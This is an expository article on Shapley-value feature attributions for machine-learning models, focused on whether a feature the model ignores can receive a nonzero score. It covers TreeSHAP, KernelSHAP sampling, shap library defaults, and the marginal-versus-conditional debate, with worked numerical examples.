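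Take the input (1, 1). With no features known, the algorithm gives each side of the first split a weight of 1/2. The expected output is 0.2 on one side and 0.8 on the other, so the value is 0.5. If $x_1$ is known, the algorithm follows only the second branch, where the value is 0.8. If $x_2$ is known, both branches return 1, so the value is 1. It is also 1 if both features are known. The scores are:

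$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_1&=\frac{1}{2}(0.8-0.5)+\frac{1}{2}(1-1)=0.15\\
\phi_2&=\frac{1}{2}(1-0.5)+\frac{1}{2}(1-0.8)=0.35
\end{aligned}$$

Removing the split on $x_1$ leaves a tree that splits once on $x_2$ and returns its value. This tree makes the same prediction as the original for every input. When $x_2$ is unknown, the algorithm averages over all 200 training rows, 100 of which have $x_2=1$, so it estimates the prediction as 0.5 whether or not $x_1$ is known. The ignored feature $x_1$ now scores zero, and $x_2$ scores 0.5.

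The table compares these scores with those from the exact conditional and marginal functions on the same 200 rows. Each cell gives the score of $x_1$, then that of $x_2$.

| Method | Tree that splits on $x_1$ first | Tree with no split on $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 0.15 and 0.35 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Exact conditional function | 0.15 and 0.35 | 0.15 and 0.35 |
| Marginal function | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |

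The path-dependent scores match the conditional ones for the first tree and the marginal ones for the second. They also depend on the position of the extra split. If a tree splits on $x_2$ first and then makes a useless split on $x_1$ in each branch, adding $x_1$ to any subset leaves its value unchanged, so $x_1$ again scores zero.

The example agrees with the general definition in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, which treats path-dependent TreeSHAP as a separate game. In this game, a feature that a tree never splits on does not affect the value of any subset, so it scores zero for that tree. Path-dependent TreeSHAP can therefore credit a feature the model ignores only if at least one tree splits on it. The exact conditional function can give a nonzero score even to a feature that no tree splits on.

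### Scores that depend on the structure of the tree

The scores differ because path-dependent TreeSHAP makes an assumption that may not hold for the data. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) describes it as an implicit assumption that the features used in splits are independent of the remaining features. In the tree without a split on $x_1$, the algorithm gives the two values of $x_2$ equal weight even when conditioning on $x_1=1$, although the correct conditional weight for $x_2=1$ is 0.8. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked about the assumption, Lundberg replied by email that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". This distribution can differ between two trees trained on the same data.

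*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* shows that the path-dependent game does not in general estimate either the conditional or the marginal game, even with a very large training set. If the features are independent, the path-dependent game reduces to the marginal game calculated from the training data.

The tree with the extra split is artificial, since a training algorithm would choose $x_2$ for the first split because it predicts the output perfectly. However, the dependence on structure does not require an obviously bad tree. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* constructs two trees for a function that uses both features. The output is 2.03 when $x_2$ is negative. When $x_2$ is positive, it is 1 for negative $x_1$ and 2 for positive $x_1$. One tree splits on $x_2$ first and the other on $x_1$ first. With the proportions of data chosen for the example,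 the two trees are almost equally good by the measures that training algorithms use to select splits.

For inputs with negative $x_1$ and positive $x_2$, which make up 27% of the data, the published proportions give these scores:

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on $x_2$ first | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on $x_1$ first | −0.29 | −0.45 |
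| Marginal function, either tree | −0.40 | −0.35 |

Both trees return the same prediction for every input, but the feature with the larger effect changes from $x_1$ to $x_2$. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another pair of equivalent trees in which the path-dependent score for $x_1$ is positive in one tree and negative in the other.

The pairs show that the scores depend on the structure of the tree, but neither is an example of the dummy failure because neither involves an ignored feature. The dummy failure requires a model that splits on a feature with no effect on its output. An illustration by Lundberg and colleagues comes close. Both of their trees contain a split whose leaves look the same after rounding, and they explain that small differences between the leaves prevented the training software from pruning it. Random forests can also split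 on a less useful feature first, because many implementations consider only a random selection of features at each split.

A boosted model can show the failure even when none of its trees contains a useless split. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so a feature can have opposite effects in different trees. Suppose one tree returns $x_1$ and another returns $x_2-x_1$. Their sum is $x_2$, so the model ignores $x_1$ although both trees use it. With the same 200 training rows and the input (1, 1), path-dependent TreeSHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5 in the first tree and −0.35 in the second, for a total of 0.15. Exact cancellation is probably rare in trained models. Near-cancellation is more plausible, and the feature's path-dependent score could then be much larger than its influence on the output.

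### Errors from sampling orders and subsets

The failures described so far occur even when Shapley values are calculated exactly. Exact calculation is often too slow with many features, since even ten can be added in 3,628,800 orders. Most software therefore estimates the values from a sample, and whether a feature the model does not use still scores exactly zero depends on how the sampling works.

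One approach to estimating Shapley values draws random orders of the features and averages each feature's marginal contributions over them. With the baseline function, an ignored feature contributes exactly zero in every order, so its average is zero even if the sample contains only one order. The same is true of the marginal function if the software uses the same background rows before and after adding the feature. Background rows are the inputs from the data that supply values for the unknown features. In a model that returns income and ignores postcode, the average income might be 50,000 dollars in one set of rows and 53,000 in the next. If the software draws new rows for each calculation, the postcode would then appear to contribute 3,000 dollars in that order by chance.

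KernelSHAP uses regression instead. Janzing and colleagues describe how it samples subsets of features and looks for scores whose sums best match the values of those subsets. In the notation used here, it minimizes

$$\sum_S w(S)\left[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\right]^2$$

with the scores of all $n$ features required to add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. The weight of a subset is

$$w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}|S|(n-|S|)}$$

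If the sum covers every subset except the empty and full sets, the solution is the exact Shapley value, so a dummy player scores zero. The solution from only a sample of these subsets can give an ignored feature a nonzero score.

For example, the model $f(x)=x_1x_2$ ignores a third feature, $x_3$. With input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0), the exact scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the sample contains only the three subsets with one feature each, all three have a value of 0, because the product is 0 unless both of the first two features are 1. The regression then finds the three scores closest to 0 that add up to 1, which are 1/3 each. The ignored feature scores 1/3, although every value in the calculation was exact. Adding the three subsets with two features each restores the correct scores.

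This error does not occur for a linear model with the marginal function, as long as the software uses the same background rows for every subset. The value of a subset is then the sum of its features' scores, plus the value of the empty set. The regression can therefore fit every subset exactly, and any sample large enough to determine the scores gives the right ones, including zero for an ignored feature. This explains why the ignored features had the most precise marginal scores in the trials by Janzing and colleagues. The other features' scores still had some error because each feature's average in the background rows differed from its true mean. An ignored feature has a coefficient of zero, which removes that error.

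An analyst can often distinguish sampling error from a real conditional score by repeating the calculation with more orders or subsets. Sampling error tends to shrink and may change sign between runs, while a conditional score settles on a nonzero value if the relationship between the features is real. In a simulation in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, the estimated conditional scores of a linear model did not vary when the features were independent, and they converged more slowly as the correlation increased. If the score for an ignored feature is unstable, the analyst may therefore need a larger sample before deciding which explanation applies.

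Sampling more feature orders or subsets does not correct errors in the estimated data distribution that come from having a limited number of rows. Two unrelated features in a sample of $n$ rows typically have a chance correlation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.05 for 442 patients and 0.006 for 25,535 survey participants. In a linear model with two features, each with variance 1, a chance correlation of 0.05 gives an ignored feature a conditional score of 0.025 times its value times the other feature's coefficient.

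### Defaults in current software

In the Python library shap, the class that runs TreeSHAP is called `TreeExplainer`. Its `feature_perturbation` setting determines the value function and defaults to `"auto"`. According to the SHAP documentation, this default uses the marginal function, which the library calls "interventional", if the user supplies background data, and path-dependent TreeSHAP otherwise. Path-dependent TreeSHAP does not need background data because the trained model already stores the number of training rows that took each branch.

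For the constructed tree that splits on $x_1$ first, the default therefore gives the ignored feature a score of 0.15 if the user passes only the model, and zero if the user also passes a background data set. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen background rows, and running time increases in proportion to their number.

The default in `TreeExplainer` has changed over time. Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that it had already changed in line with their argument for the marginal function, and the SHAP documentation cites their work when describing the interventional option. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* lists that option as the default in 2023. Version 0.47.0, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 5, 2025, added the `"auto"` option.

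Users who want to divide a classifier's predicted probability, rather than its raw output, must use the interventional option. Another setting, `approximate`, replaces the average over all orders with a single order, the one in which the features appear along the input's path through the tree. In the constructed example, the expected output goes from 0.5 at the top of the tree to 0.8 after the split on $x_1$, and then to 1 after the split on $x_2$. The approximation therefore gives $x_1$ a score of 0.3 and $x_2$ a score of 0.2, so the ignored feature receives more credit than the one that determines the prediction. The documentation warns that this setting lacks the consistency guarantees of Shapley values and puts too much weight on lower splits, although in this tree the top split receives more credit than the lower one.

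Libraries follow different rules. The tree explainer in shapiq, another Python library for Shapley values, uses the path-dependent version by default but also offers the interventional one. Two analysts who report "SHAP values" for the same model may therefore have used different value functions, and only one of them may have given an ignored feature a score of zero.

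## The view that an ignored feature must score zero

Software defaults differ on whether an ignored feature can receive credit, and some researchers think it should not. They want scores to describe how the program computes its output, so they require the model-level dummy property. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, came to this view by asking how to audit a program for discrimination. Janzing and colleagues gave a causal argument for it, and Sundararajan and Najmi gave an axiomatic one. Rozenfeld later argued that the conditional function treats correlation as causation.

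### Auditing a program for discrimination

Datta and colleagues describe a moving company that uses a program to help with hiring. The program's inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. Both correlate with the hiring decisions and with each other, so correlations cannot show which of them the program uses. The answer matters legally because the company might be able to defend using lifting ability as a business necessity.

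Their test changes the program's inputs. In the example, the program approves 20% of the women. An analyst replaces the gender in each woman's record with a random value, leaves the rest unchanged and runs the program again. The number of approvals stays the same. Randomizing lifting ability instead increases the hiring of women by 20%, so the analyst concludes that lifting ability has more influence. If the program uses only lifting ability, the influence of gender is exactly zero, however strongly the two are correlated.

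Changing one input at a time can miss an influence. Suppose a program approves only people who are both old and rich. It will still reject a young, poor applicant if the analyst changes only their age or only their wealth. Datta and colleagues therefore replace whole sets of inputs and combine the results with Shapley's formula. Their game starts from the complete record and removes features, whereas the marginal game starts with nothing known and adds them. For a single prediction, the two games give the same Shapley values, because each order of removing features corresponds to the reverse order of adding them. Datta and colleagues' definition draws the replaced features jointly, as the marginal function does, although Sundararajan and Najmi describe the method as drawing every feature separately from its own distribution.

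Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar argument based on fairness. Even when a model ignores a feature, as a reviewer requires, a large conditional score for that feature could convince the reviewer that the model is sensitive to it.

The error could also affect audits that use Shapley values as data. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a classifier trained to predict a protected attribute, such as gender, from the Shapley values of a model's decisions. If the classifier does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the model treats the groups differently. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, which is unrelated to gender in this data set, and ignores working hours, which are related to both income and gender. The marginal function gives hours a score of zero and income a score that depends on income alone, so the scores can't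 be used to predict gender. The conditional function gives hours a score that varies with the applicant's hours, and the classifier could use that score to predict gender. The audit would then wrongly find unequal treatment.

A score of zero for gender does not prove that a program is fair. Datta and colleagues point out that a program can discriminate without receiving the protected attribute, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. *Null importance* distinguishes several fairness criteria by the kind of irrelevance they require. One, demographic parity, requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. The moving company's program could ignore gender and still fail this criterion. The fairness argument therefore supports a score of zero when an auditor asks whether the program uses the feature, but an auditor might also ask other questions.

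### Intervening on the program's inputs

Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the difference between observing a value and setting it. They start with three variables that share a hidden common cause and that all affect an outcome $Y$. If someone observes that $X_1=x_1$, this also changes what they should expect $X_2$ and $X_3$ to be. If someone sets $X_1$ to $x_1$ from outside, the other two variables keep their usual distribution. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(X_1=x_1)$ for setting a value. For discrete variables, the expected outcome is then

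$$E[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)]=\sum_{x_2,x_3}E[Y\mid x_1,x_2,x_3]\,P(x_2,x_3)$$

The weights $P(x_2,x_3)$ do not depend on $x_1$. Replacing them with $P(x_2,x_3\mid x_1)$ would give the expected outcome after observing $x_1$, which mixes the effect of $X_1$ with the effects of the other two variables.

They apply the same reasoning to a trained model in four steps:

1. Separate each real attribute $\tilde X_j$ from the input $X_j$ that the program receives. The two are normally equal, but an analyst can enter an income of 90,000 dollars for an applicant who earns 50,000.
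2. Treat the inputs as causes of $Y$, which now stands for the program's output and not for the fact about the world that the program is trying to predict.
3. Set the inputs in $S$ to the values $x_S$. This cuts their connection to the real attributes. The remaining inputs still copy the real attributes, so they keep their joint distribution.
4. Average the program's output over the remaining inputs.

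In symbols, the last two steps are:

$$\begin{aligned}
E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]&=\sum_{x_{\bar S}}f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,P(x_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S))\\
&=\sum_{x_{\bar S}}f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,P(x_{\bar S})\\
&=v_{\text{marg}}(S)
\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows because changing one input to the program does not change the others. The result is the marginal value function, which gives an ignored feature a score of zero.

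The only causal fact the derivation needs is that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any program of this kind. It does not require knowing how an applicant's real attributes affect each other, because the analyst changes only the inputs. The derivation holds whether postcode affects income, income affects where the applicant lives, or their parents' wealth affects both.

Predicting what would happen if an applicant actually moved house requires knowing how the attributes affect one another. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) leaves a method that needs this knowledge out of its analysis because the causal structure of the data is hard to obtain.

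*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes the marginal function as an intervention "under a causal graph with no feature dependencies". This matches Janzing and colleagues' argument only if "dependencies" means causal links between the program's inputs. Janzing and colleagues allow the real attributes to depend on one another in any way, and the inputs that the analyst does not set stay correlated with one another.

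The argument has been influential. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) adopts the marginal function because it has a causal interpretation and the most common software uses it. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) treats Janzing and colleagues' method as the same as the average over random baselines that Sundararajan and Najmi describe, so the causal and axiomatic arguments partly support the same scores.

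Critics can accept the derivation and still reject its premise that a score should measure the effect of changing a program's inputs. *Null importance* holds that no definition of feature importance is universally correct. It treats whether a model uses a feature and how that feature relates statistically to an outcome as different scientific questions. Sarpong and Commey call the marginal function the natural choice for debugging and for discovering how a model works, assuming the features can be changed independently. An analyst can always change a program's inputs independently. However, *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which uses the conditional function by default, warns that averages over impossible combinations can be undefined.

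Janzing and colleagues require the dummy property to hold for the model, but they require symmetry to hold only for the game. For the model $x+y$ at the input (2, 2), the two features score 0.5 and 0.1, which Sundararajan and Najmi count as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues accept these scores because the first feature's average is 1.5 and the second's is 1.9, so the first contributes more to the prediction's deviation from its average. The causal argument explains why they treat the two axioms differently. Two features that the model treats alike can have different effects relative to their averages, but changing an ignored feature has no effect on the prediction.

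### Conditioning as an assumption about causes

Rozenfeld applies the causal analysis to the conditional function. Suppose two features are correlated because the first causes the second. Some causal versions of the Shapley value then use only the order in which the cause joins before its effect:

$$\phi_1=v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset),\qquad \phi_2=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})$$

If the second feature causes the first, only the opposite order counts. Rozenfeld shows that averaging the scores from these two causal structures gives the conditional Shapley values, and concludes that the conditional function adds causal links that do not exist, since it gives the same scores even when a hidden third factor causes both features.

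In the earlier linear example, the model returns the second feature and ignores the first, the two features have a correlation of 0.8, and the explained input is (1, 1).

| Assumed causal structure | Score of the ignored feature | Score of the used feature |
|---|---|---|
| The ignored feature causes the used one | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The used feature causes the ignored one | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two, equal to the conditional scores | 0.4 | 0.6 |

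The averaging proves little, because two features can be added in only two orders, and averaging a feature's contributions over both orders gives its Shapley value for any value function. The causal interpretation comes from the conditional expectations. If the first feature causes the second and no other variable causes both, the expected output is the same whether the first is set to a value or observed at that value.

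Rozenfeld states that the conclusion holds for any number of features but does not derive it. Rozenfeld describes the conditional function as creating links in both directions between each pair of correlated features and averaging the results. A slightly different claim is true: the conditional Shapley value averages a feature's causal effects over $n!$ imagined causal structures, one for each order of the $n$ features. In each structure, every feature causes all the later ones, and there are no hidden common causes. Setting the first $k$ features therefore gives the same distribution for the rest as observing them, so every contribution in that order is a causal effect in that structure.

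The imagined causal links can also join uncorrelated features. In the earlier example with three features, $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent, $X_2$ is their sum, and the model returns $x_1$. The score of 1/6 for $X_3$ comes entirely from the order in which $X_2$ joins first and $X_3$ joins next. In the causal structure for that order, $X_3$ causes $X_1$.

The mathematical result therefore extends beyond two features, but it does not show that an analyst who uses the conditional function believes in any of these causes. The same score also measures how much the expected prediction changes, on average, when an analyst learns the feature's value, and this interpretation is not causal. Rozenfeld sets this interpretation aside because "explainability is about causality". The criticism applies to anyone who interprets a conditional score as the effect of changing a feature.

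Rozenfeld also does not require zero in every case, and welcomes methods that include real causal knowledge, which can credit an ignored feature for its indirect effects. If the ignored feature in the table caused the used one, its score would be 0.8. When the causal structure is unknown, Rozenfeld prefers the marginal function and regards its reliance on off-manifold inputs as a practical problem that analysts can often reduce.

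### The uniqueness theorem for baseline Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi wanted a uniqueness theorem with axioms about the model. Requiring ignored features to score zero is not enough, even together with model-level versions of efficiency, linearity and symmetry, because infinitely many methods satisfy all four axioms when features are continuous.

One of these is Integrated Gradients, which moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the explained input and adds up the model's response to each feature along the way. The baseline Shapley method moves each feature in a single step. For the model $(x_1+x_2)^3$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), Integrated Gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 for $x_1$ and 36 for $x_2$, while the baseline Shapley method divides it into 170 and 46. Both methods give zero to a feature the model ignores.

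To single out the baseline method, Sundararajan and Najmi add two axioms:

- Affine Scale Invariance. Changing a feature's units or zero point, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change its score.
- Demand Monotonicity. If the model's output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature in the explained input never lowers its score.

They state that the baseline method is the only one that satisfies these two axioms together with dummy, linearity and symmetry, under minor technical conditions. The theorem also requires efficiency, which the published list leaves out. Without it, a method that halved every baseline score would satisfy all five axioms.

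The conditional function can violate Demand Monotonicity as well as the dummy property. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model $100x+y$ with three equally likely inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 while $x$ stays at 1 increases the output from 100 to 101. But the conditional score of $y$ falls from about 16.1 to −7.9, because in this data set $x$ is always 1 when $y$ is 0. Someone reading the scores could conclude that the output falls as $y$ rises.

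The proof reduces attribution to cost sharing, a problem economists had already studied, in which a cost is divided among the people who cause it. In a cost-sharing problem, the baseline is zero, the explained input has no negative values, and the output never falls when a feature rises. To meet these conditions, Sundararajan and Najmi first use Affine Scale Invariance to measure every feature as its distance from the baseline. They then write the model as the difference between two functions that never fall when a feature rises. By linearity, the model's scores are the first function's scores minus the second's. A 1999 theorem by Friedman and Moulin determines the scores for each function.

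For example, when both features lie between 0 and 1, the model $x_1x_2-2x_1$ falls as $x_1$ rises. Adding $2x_1+2x_2$ gives $x_1x_2+2x_2$, which never falls when either feature rises. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), $x_1$ and $x_2$ score 0.5 and 2.5 for the sum, and 2 each for the added function. Subtracting gives scores of −1.5 and 0.5 for the original model.

The reduction is open to dispute. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011), which Sundararajan co-wrote, said it was unclear whether uniqueness results for cost sharing applied to attribution. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) identifies a gap in the later proof. A method can satisfy linearity and Affine Scale Invariance and still give negative scores in a cost-sharing problem. Negative scores are not valid cost shares, so theorems about cost-sharing methods need not apply to such a method.

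That objection concerns a parallel theorem about Integrated Gradients, but the theorem for baseline Shapley values uses the same reduction. Demand Monotonicity may repair the proof for baseline Shapley values. If a feature scores zero at its baseline value and the model's output never falls as the feature rises, then raising the feature cannot make its score negative. Sundararajan and Najmi's proof does not include this step.

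Even if the proof is sound, the theorem takes the baseline as given. Sundararajan and Najmi consider it useful to be able to choose the baseline. For example, if a lender has rejected an applicant, the analyst can choose a baseline with the applicant's age, so that age scores zero and the explanation covers only features the applicant can change. They acknowledge that users must then choose a baseline and understand how it affects the scores.

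When no baseline is an obvious choice, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging the scores over random baselines, which gives the marginal scores. These keep the dummy property, linearity and Demand Monotonicity, but they can lose symmetry, as in the earlier example of the model $x+y$. The theorem therefore does not single out the marginal function that Janzing and colleagues defend.

The theorem also assumes the model-level dummy property, so it gives no independent reason to accept that property. Datta and colleagues support the property but find additivity, which is part of the theorem's linearity axiom, hard to justify for measures of influence. For the game, they prefer the axioms of symmetry, efficiency and a form of monotonicity, which also lead to Shapley's formula.

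### Baseline scores as a special case of conditional scores

Sundararajan and Najmi construct an artificial distribution under which conditional scores approach baseline scores, which complicates the claim that the two methods differ in kind. Each feature independently takes its baseline value with probability $1-\epsilon$. If the features in $S$ are known, all the others therefore take their baseline values with probability $(1-\epsilon)^{n-|S|}$. This probability approaches 1 as $\epsilon$ approaches 0, so the conditional value approaches $f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$, which is the baseline value.

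For the model $x_1x_2$ with input (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) and $\epsilon=0.01$, the conditional value is 0.0001 with no features known, 0.01 with one known and 1 with both known. Each feature's conditional score is 0.49995, compared with a baseline score of 0.5. So whether an ignored feature can receive credit depends on the distribution, not on conditioning itself.

An independent distribution, which rules out credit for unused features, may also be easier to explain. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts rated scores computed by drawing each missing feature separately as the clearest of the variants they saw. Their ratings measure how well people understand the scores, not whether the scores are correct.

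The artificial distribution describes no real population. It depends on the input being explained, so an analyst who explains two loan decisions needs two distributions, even with the same model and data. Conditioning on real data uses the relationships found in the applicant data, which Sundararajan and Najmi's construction removes in advance.

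## The view that a non-zero score can be correct

Conditional scores depend on how the features are related in the data. Sundararajan and Najmi object to them for this reason, but other researchers see it as a reason to use them. Some think a score should always take these relationships into account, because the marginal value function uses the model's predictions for people who could not exist. Others think the right value function depends on what the analyst wants to know. On either view, a feature that the model ignores can deserve a non-zero score.

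### Predictions for people who do not exist

To calculate a marginal score, an analyst combines feature values from different people and runs the model on the result. In Rozenfeld's example, nobody under 16 can hold a driving licence, but the marginal function may combine a 15-year-old's age with an adult's licence. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives another example from US census records, a person who has never married but is also a husband.

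Training fits a model to real examples, so it does little to control the model's output for unrealistic combinations of feature values. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) presents this as the clearest reason to avoid the marginal function, especially for neural networks, which often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs.

A meaningless output can affect a real person's scores. In a constructed example, an insurer covers three groups: people under 16 (20% of customers), older people without a licence (20%) and older people with one (60%). Its model predicts a yearly cost of 500 dollars for every customer with a licence and zero for the rest. The model also returns some number for a licence holder under 16, although no such customer exists.

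Take an older customer with a licence. The average prediction is 300 dollars, so the scores for age and licence must add up to 200. When only the licence is known, the marginal function gives a weight of 80% to the correct cost of 500 dollars and 20% to the number for the impossible customer. The scores therefore depend on that number:

| Output for a licence holder under 16 | Marginal scores of age and licence | Conditional scores of age and licence |
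|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 150 | 37.5 and 162.5 |
| 500 | 0 and 200 | 37.5 and 162.5 |
| 2,000 | −150 and 350 | 37.5 and 162.5 |

The model uses age in the first and third rows but not in the second, where it returns 500 dollars for any licence holder. Every real customer gets the same prediction in all three cases, so whether the model uses age depends entirely on its output for a customer who cannot exist. Frye and colleagues make the general point that if the features always satisfy some constraint, a programmer can use it to rewrite the model's formula without changing any prediction for real data.

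Rozenfeld replies that the marginal function is sound in theory and that its difficulties come from sparse data or a model that extrapolates poorly. He argues that analysts can often fix these practical problems at least partly, even when some combinations are impossible. His reply is strongest for combinations that are rare but possible. If the insurer has few 17-year-old drivers, it can collect more records. But no amount of data can determine the cost of insuring a licensed 15-year-old, so any remedy has to rest on an assumption about how the model should extrapolate. Rozenfeld leaves the remedies to a later paper.

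A defender of the marginal function could also answer that the program's output for the impossible customer is a fact about the program. An engineer testing the software might want to know that output, but a real customer has less reason to care, because it does not affect any real premium.

Off-manifold inputs can distort scores even when the model handles them correctly. Frye and colleagues generated sets of 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained an isolation forest, a tree-based method for detecting outliers, and it classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features had the five highest scores. A quarter of the marginal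 explanations were wrong when there was little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Far fewer of the conditional explanations were wrong.

The marginal function did badly because combining two normal points can create an outlier. Suppose three binary features are equal in almost all the data, half the time at 0 and half at 1, and a detector returns 1 whenever they differ. The explained input is (1, 0, 0), where the first feature differs from the other two. Fixing only the second feature at 0, a normal value, raises the marginal value from about 0 to 1/2, because the features differ in half of the combined inputs. The marginal scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while the conditional scores are about 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The detector is right about every combined input, so better extrapolation would not change the marginal scores.

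The test assumes that the right explanation of an outlier is the set of features that break the usual pattern in the data. This is a natural standard for outlier detection, but it already depends on relationships in the data that only the conditional function takes into account.

### What a conditional score measures

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland want the value of a subset of features to resemble the model's prediction for a person when only the features in that subset are known. The conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error, and learning a feature the model ignores can change that guess.

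Aas and colleagues also compared methods on simulated data, because real explanations generally have no ground truth. In one experiment with ten features, the scores from the original KernelSHAP, which uses the marginal function, had a mean absolute error of 1.182. Their best method for estimating conditional scores had an error of 0.199. But they had defined the true scores as the exact conditional ones, so these errors measure only how well each method estimates conditional scores.

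The choice can matter a great deal in practice. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions, and sorted related features into 12 groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most according to the conditional estimates and lowered it most according to KernelSHAP. Based on their simulations, they believed the conditional answer was more correct.

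Frye and colleagues connect conditional scores to the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose a model is ideal, meaning that its output is the true probability $p(y\mid x)$ of an outcome $y$ given all the features. Averaging over the unknown features then gives the true probability given the known ones:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\sum_{x_{\bar S}}p(y\mid x_S,x_{\bar S})\,p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)=p(y\mid x_S)$$

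The scores of an ideal model therefore describe how informative each feature is about the outcome, whatever formula the model uses. To test this on a real model, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and calculated each feature's average contribution to accuracy. These contributions agreed with the first forest's conditional scores, averaged over the data.

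A feature's association with an outcome can have the opposite sign from its effect on the prediction. Frye and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death from disease severity and treatment intensity. Suppose that severe disease adds 0.5 to the predicted risk and intensive treatment subtracts 0.1. Half of the patients have severe disease. Doctors treat 90% of them intensively, but only 10% of the others.

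For a severely ill patient who receives intensive treatment, the treatment's marginal score is −0.05 and its conditional score is 0.07. The marginal score is negative because the model predicts a lower risk for treated patients than for equally ill untreated patients. The conditional score is positive because intensive treatment suggests that a patient is severely ill. A doctor who took the positive score as the effect of treatment would make a serious mistake, but an insurer who knew only that the patient was receiving intensive treatment would be right to raise the estimated risk.

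### Choosing the value function by its purpose

Hugh Chen and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right value function depends on the analyst's purpose. An analyst who wants to explain a particular model should use the marginal function, while one who wants to learn about the world through a model may prefer the conditional one. They consider the first purpose more common in explainable AI.

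*Shapley Explanations*, an online review, similarly distinguishes explanations of the model from explanations of the world. Its example is a loan applicant who asks what would happen with a higher income. The model alone is enough to answer this if the applicant means entering a larger number on the form, but not if the applicant means earning more, because savings might then rise too. The review traces the dispute to earlier work on linear regression, where statisticians disagreed about whether an unused variable could be important.

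Chen and colleagues tested their position with one experiment for each purpose. The first used data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression model to predict whether borrowers would default, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal score and by conditional score. They then replaced up to ten of the applicant's values with averages, one at a time in the order of each ranking, and recorded the model's predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking.

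The success measure guarantees this result. In logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, so replacing feature $i$ with its average lowers them by $\beta_i(x_i-E[X_i])$, which is the feature's marginal score in a linear model. Ranking features from highest to lowest marginal score therefore ranks them by the quantity the experiment measures, so no other ranking can do better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the reason, which is that changing a feature the model does not use has no effect on its output.

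The experiment still fairly illustrates a question about the model. It does not show that marginal scores give applicants good advice, because it treats every feature as changeable, including any that an applicant cannot alter, and holds the rest of the record fixed.

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random to be causal and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. At each position in the ranking, the conditional scores had recovered more causal genes than the marginal scores, and both did better than a random order.

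Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and set the coefficients of the others to zero. If it drops the causal gene, the marginal function gives that gene no credit, but the conditional function can still give it some. This is the strongest argument for crediting an ignored feature, because a biologist choosing genes for further tests doesn't care which of the correlated genes the model happened to keep.

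This success measure does not guarantee that the conditional function will do better, but the setup favors it, because the correct answer depends on the process that generated the data and Lasso often omits genes that belong in that answer. With a better model, the result can reverse. Suppose genes A and B are independent, vary equally and both cause the response, while gene C always equals A + B but has no effect. A model correctly returns A + B and ignores C. The marginal function credits only A and B. The conditional function gives each gene a score equal to half its deviation from its average. Since C varies more than A or B, it ranks first, even though it is the only gene of the three that does not cause the response.

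Chen and colleagues then changed the model instead of the value function, replacing Lasso with Elastic Net, another form of linear regression. Lasso penalizes only the absolute sizes of the coefficients, whereas Elastic Net also penalizes their squares. If two identical genes need a total coefficient of 1, Lasso's penalty is the same however the model divides it between them. The sum of the squares is smallest when each gene gets 0.5, so Elastic Net spreads the coefficient over both.

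The marginal scores recovered more causal genes with Elastic Net than with Lasso, and did about as well as the Lasso model's conditional scores. Elastic Net took a few seconds to fit, while the estimation needed for the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. A researcher who wants to learn about the world may therefore not need to credit features that a model ignores, because a different model can use them. A bank explaining a past decision cannot switch models, because it has to explain the one that made the decision.

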